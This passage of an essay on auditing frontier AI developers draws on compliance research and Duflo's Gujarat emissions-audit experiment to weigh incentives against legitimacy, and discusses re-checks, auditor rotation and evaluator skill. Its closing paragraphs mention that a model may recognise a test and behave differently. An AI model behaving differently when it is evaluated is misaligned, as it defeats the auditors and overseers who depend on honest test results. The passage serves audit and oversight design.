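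Posch is more favourable to the theory. He used a field trial in Scotland and several experiments with people recruited online in Britain and the United States, and found that most of the causal evidence was consistent with it. He also found that a sense of duty to obey affected whether people complied, while a feeling that an authority shared their values affected whether they would cooperate. If companies behaved similarly, a developer could hand over its logs because it respected the law but volunteer information only if it shared the auditor's aims. This would give the acceptance view some support on its central point. However, a person answering questions online about the police is in a very different position from a compliance officer whose employer is about to release a model.

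The study closest to a regulatory setting is *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders* (Murphy, Bradford and Jackson, 2016), which surveyed 359 tax offenders three times. It found that fair treatment was linked to later compliance through the offenders' belief that the authority was legitimate. Repeated surveys are better than a single one because they show what people thought before they decided whether to comply, but they can't rule out that some other difference between the offenders explains both their views and their compliance.

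The evidence for changing incentives is therefore better than the evidence for building legitimacy, at least for companies. Duflo and her colleagues changed the rules for a random set of businesses and measured their pollution. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on legitimacy, such as training inspectors to treat a random half of factories more respectfully and counting how many faults each group volunteered. Legitimacy could still make companies more candid, and fair procedures are worth having anyway. But a legislature that wants candour has more reason to pay auditors properly and check their work than to rely on fair procedures.

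### Chimneys and frontier models

The Facebook case probably resembles an audit of a frontier developer more closely than the Gujarat experiment does. Like Facebook, a frontier developer is a large software company whose systems an outsider can hardly understand without help from its staff. Its managers can describe an impressive safety programme, and an auditor short of time may check the description instead of the systems, which is almost the same risk as in the Facebook case. The Gujarat reform would need more adaptation to suit audits of AI developers.

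It succeeded partly because there was something definite to measure. The limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and re-checkers used the same equipment and procedures. AI evaluators have no agreed limit for most dangers, and their results depend heavily on their skill. One evaluator might get a model to complete two of ten hacking tasks, while another with better tools gets it to complete six, and both could be reporting honestly. If the weaker evaluator did the re-check, the better one would lose a bonus for agreement because it had found more.

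AI models would be easier to re-check than industrial plants in one respect: a second evaluator can test an exact copy of the same model with the same questions, while a plant's emissions change from day to day. An audit law could require developers to preserve the tested version for this purpose. Re-checks would then work well for fixed tests and for records such as incident logs, but less well for a broad judgement about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

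The number of auditors and companies also matters. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, so the researchers could assign them at random and later rank them by accuracy. With five frontier developers, re-checking 20 per cent of the audits would mean one re-check a year. A government could afford to repeat parts of all five audits instead, if it could find enough qualified people. Random assignment among three or four evaluators would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one, but some of them may have close ties to the company or lack the skills needed.

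Changing auditors often would also waste the kind of knowledge that METR's researchers gained only on their third visit to OpenAI. Duflo and her colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn how a client works, which seems sensible for AI. A long assignment could make an auditor friendlier to the developer, but this would be less dangerous if the developer could neither dismiss nor pay the auditor.

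A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, even if the developer's managers don't intend to deceive anyone. The plants in Gujarat posed a simple version of this problem, because they knew the audit dates and could run their filters on those days. Unannounced re-checks made that harder.

A developer's acceptance would not solve this problem, since its own engineers could be fooled too. Auditors would need tests that a model can't easily tell from ordinary work, and records of what it does when nobody is testing it. A willing developer could make both easier to get, but a law could also require developers to keep the records and give auditors access to the systems where their models normally work.
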